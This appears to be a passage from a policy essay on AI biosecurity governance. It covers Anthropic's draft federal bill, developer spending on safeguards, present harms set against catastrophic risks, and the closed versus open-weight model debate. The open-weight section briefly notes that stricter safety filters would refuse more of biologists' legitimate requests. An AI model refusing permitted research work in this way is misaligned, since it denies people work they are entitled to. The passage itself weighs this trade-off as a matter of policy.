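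Around the same time, Sam Altman of OpenAI met officials and members of Congress to discuss stronger duties for developers. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test frontier models and submit to independent evaluation, and evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic said in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law, and whether its draft meets that standard is open to dispute.

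Spending on safeguards is harder to judge as evidence of developers' motives. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told the US government that many developers had invested considerable resources in voluntary protection against biological misuse. Classifiers need extra computing, which costs money, and sending Fable's biology questions to an older model makes the product worse for paying customers. A company that wanted only publicity could issue the warning and skip the restriction. But restrictions can also bring in revenue, since a vetted programme may attract large drug companies that want a supplier with a cautious reputation. The spending shows that developers act on their warnings, which is evidence that the warnings aren't only advertising, but it doesn't show why developers first issued them.

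There appear to be no published figures on how many people AI companies employ to work on each risk. Such figures would give outsiders firmer evidence of a company's priorities than press statements do, for example by showing whether it employed fifty people on weapons misuse and two on discrimination, or the reverse.

The Johns Hopkins center, RAND and the head of MI5 share AI developers' concern. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70 percent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines people who see the danger now with those who expect it later, and security specialists may be readier to see threats than biologists are. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists have not reached a consensus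 on the level of risk, but he also thinks they and policymakers are unprepared for it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) that governments need to understand what biological models can do before regulating them.

### Attention to present harms

Developers defend their priorities by pointing to severity, since an event that would kill millions can account for most of the expected harm even if it is rare. But when probabilities are this uncertain, a large enough hypothetical disaster will outweigh any present harm. Severity is also an incomplete guide to spending, because the next million dollars should go where it prevents the most harm, which may not be where the most harm is. If a developer has already spent heavily on biological safeguards, a modest sum for fraud or harassment might do more good.

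The evidence that bioweapons have crowded out other subjects is weak. They plainly haven't done so in national politics. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to work on data centres, cybersecurity, workers' welfare and civil rights as well as frontier safety, and the White House accord's latest deadlines deal with runaway software. Kaelber (2026) does observe in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic's disclosure of its biological cases intensified the debate over slowing AI, which was already under way.

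Crowding out is easier to see in the wording of laws. Under Anthropic's draft, as reported, no amount of discrimination or fraud could justify blocking a model. Supporters can answer that other laws already cover discrimination and fraud, and that the power to shut down a product should be narrow. The EU code partly avoids the problem by requiring signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, including risks to fundamental rights.

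### Open-weight models

A closed developer's safeguards accomplish much less if refused users can turn to an equally capable open-weight model. Suppose 100 people ask a closed model for dangerous help and its safeguards stop 90. If no comparable model is available, all 90 go without help. If two thirds of them get the same help from an open-weight model, only 30 go without. Improving the safeguards to stop 99 people would then deny help to only three more people instead of nine, while biologists would probably still face all the stricter filter's extra refusals of legitimate requests.

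Some refused users would not switch to an open-weight model, because the largest ones need expensive hardware or a hosting service, and not everyone knows which of the many altered versions to trust. But an open-weight model also takes away the chance of detection. RAND's researchers stress that an attacker may try models from several suppliers, each of which would see only an ambiguous fragment of the activity. They want a central body to put the fragments together, but it would receive none from a model running on a private computer.

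Critics say this argument gives closed developers a commercial advantage, intended or not, because only a company that keeps control of its model can meet a rule that requires it to monitor users, vet biologists or withdraw the product. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims open models are dangerous should identify the threat, establish how large it already is and how good existing defences are, and then show what open models add. They found the research of the time insufficient to do this for several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reached a similar conclusion about biology later that year.

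Both papers' descriptions of the models are now out of date, but the test Kapoor and colleagues proposed is still good. Later trials provide part of the evidence they asked for. The trials found clear gains on written biology tasks but no measurable gain in completed laboratory work. The laboratory trial used closed models without their classifiers, so its result is also relevant to open models of similar ability. The case for restricting open weights is therefore stronger than it was in 2024, but still incomplete.

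The head of AI at Meta, which has released many open-weight models, signed the June letter alongside the closed developers, so the dispute doesn't divide neatly by business model either. The letter's remedy, screening DNA orders, favors neither open-weight nor closed developers, because a supplier can screen an order without knowing which model, if any, the customer consulted.

National rules cover only some of the models and DNA suppliers. ChinaTalk argues that China's AI industry is harder to govern through model safeguards because it is more open-source, that its developers have done a worse job of blocking dangerous biology, and that China has about a third of the world's DNA suppliers. It proposes adding DNA screening to the agenda of the talks between the US and Chinese governments. A bill before the House would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, which may protect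 federal data but would not stop terrorists from using the models.

A closed developer's safeguards can still delay the most dangerous help until open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a year, the delay is about a year, slightly longer than the 340 days the American screening policy needs to take full effect. A two-month delay would be much less useful. Anthropic measured such a gap between models when it tested them on drone guidance. Testers could run the leading open and closed models through the same biology tasks every few months and tell governments how long they have to prepare.
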